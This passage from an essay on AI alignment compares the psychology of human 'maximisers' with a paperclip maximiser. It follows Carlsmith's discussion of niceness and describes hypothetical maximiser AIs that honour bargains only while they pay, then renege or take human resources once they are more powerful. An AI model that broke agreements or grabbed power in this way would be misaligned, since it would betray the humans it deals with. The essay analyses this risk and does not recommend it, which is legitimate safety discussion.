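The word "maximiser" has another meaning in psychology. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002), Barry Schwartz and colleagues used it for people who feel they must find the best option. They contrasted them with "satisficers", a term based on the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing something good enough.

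The researchers wrote a 13-item questionnaire to measure the trait. People rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I never settle for second best". Another item said that they often check other radio stations even when they are fairly happy with what is on. High scorers tended to be less happy and more prone to regret. When some participants played the ultimatum game, high scorers were less satisfied with the results.

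People like this may well find it hard to compromise. Like them, a paperclip maximiser always prefers the better of two options. But it compares only the options it has, including the option to keep looking, and it accounts for the resources that looking would use. Suppose searching for another wire supplier would use the equivalent of 5 paperclips and have a 10% chance of saving 40. The expected saving is 4, so it stays with its current supplier. It also has no reason to regret the deals it missed, because regret wouldn't make any more paperclips.

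An agent that wants only "enough" can be harder to bargain with than a maximiser. Suppose it needs at least 600 of the 900 units of steel for a project and has no other use for steel. If it fights a staple maximiser for the stock, it has a 2/3 chance of winning, and the fight destroys 10% of the steel, leaving 810 units for the winner. If the staple maximiser offers it 550 units, it fights, because accepting would leave it without enough. A paperclip maximiser with the same odds would take the 550 units, because it expects only 540 from fighting.

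Schwartz later popularised the psychological meaning in *The Paradox of Choice* (2004). Some people may have had that meaning in mind when they first heard of a paperclip maximiser, but there seems to be no study of this.

### Concessions that last only while they pay

People's suspicion of maximisers is partly reasonable, and Carlsmith's description of what he calls niceness helps to explain why. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want for its own sake. If a group of aliens don't want to die, a nice agent has a reason not to kill them, even if it doesn't share their values and could get away with killing them. A paperclip maximiser would leave them alone only if doing so led to more paperclips.

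Carlsmith doesn't think a strange goal is enough to make an agent dangerous. He imagines a human sect whose members are kind and law-abiding but spend their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in their gardens and garages. A liberal society would have no more reason to stop them than to stop stamp collectors.

He then supposes that the sect grows richer, entirely by honest means, until it is more powerful than all other groups combined. He says it would be natural to wonder whether its members would then begin to covet everyone else's property, but asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that they never would.

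Nobody could safely assume that a paperclip maximiser would keep a bargain after becoming more powerful. If it had agreed to take 585 of the 900 units of steel and then built much better weapons, it would reopen the bargain unless something else held it to the agreement. Members of Carlsmith's sect also like paperclips, but they would keep to 585.

Both kinds of agent might have signed the same agreement and behaved identically until the balance of power shifted. Carlsmith writes that in Yudkowsky's picture of the future, only power and ethics can make a boundary hold, and the AIs have all the power and no ethics. Carlsmith is less sure that the AIs will have all the power. He thinks there may be important stages when humans and AIs are roughly equal in power and tolerance has practical benefits for both. But a maximiser that was tolerant only for those benefits would stop being tolerant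 once they ran out.

Niceness also has limits. If an agent gives only some weight to other people's wishes, a large enough gain could outweigh them. Carlsmith notes that a rule the agent may break when the stakes are high enough has the same weakness, because the resources of a whole universe could exceed almost any limit. Even if the sect respected everyone's rights forever, he would consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly all reachable resources became paperclips. He compares a dispute over distant galaxies to two countries racing to settle empty land, which is a serious conflict but not an invasion.

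The same suspicion applies to maximisers with much more attractive goals. Carlsmith points out that an agent that wanted only to maximise pleasure could also, in theory, create more of it by using the atoms in human bodies for something else. It might agree to leave people alone, and mean it, for as long as keeping the agreement produced more pleasure than breaking it.

People do seem wary of those who reason like this. In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments*, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett (2016) compared people who would sacrifice one person to save several with people who refused to. Participants generally preferred the refusers as partners and trusted them with more money in an economic game. The experiments didn't test whether participants expected their partners to turn down a deal. But some people who say that nobody could bargain with a maximiser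 may mean that they wouldn't trust it to keep the bargain.
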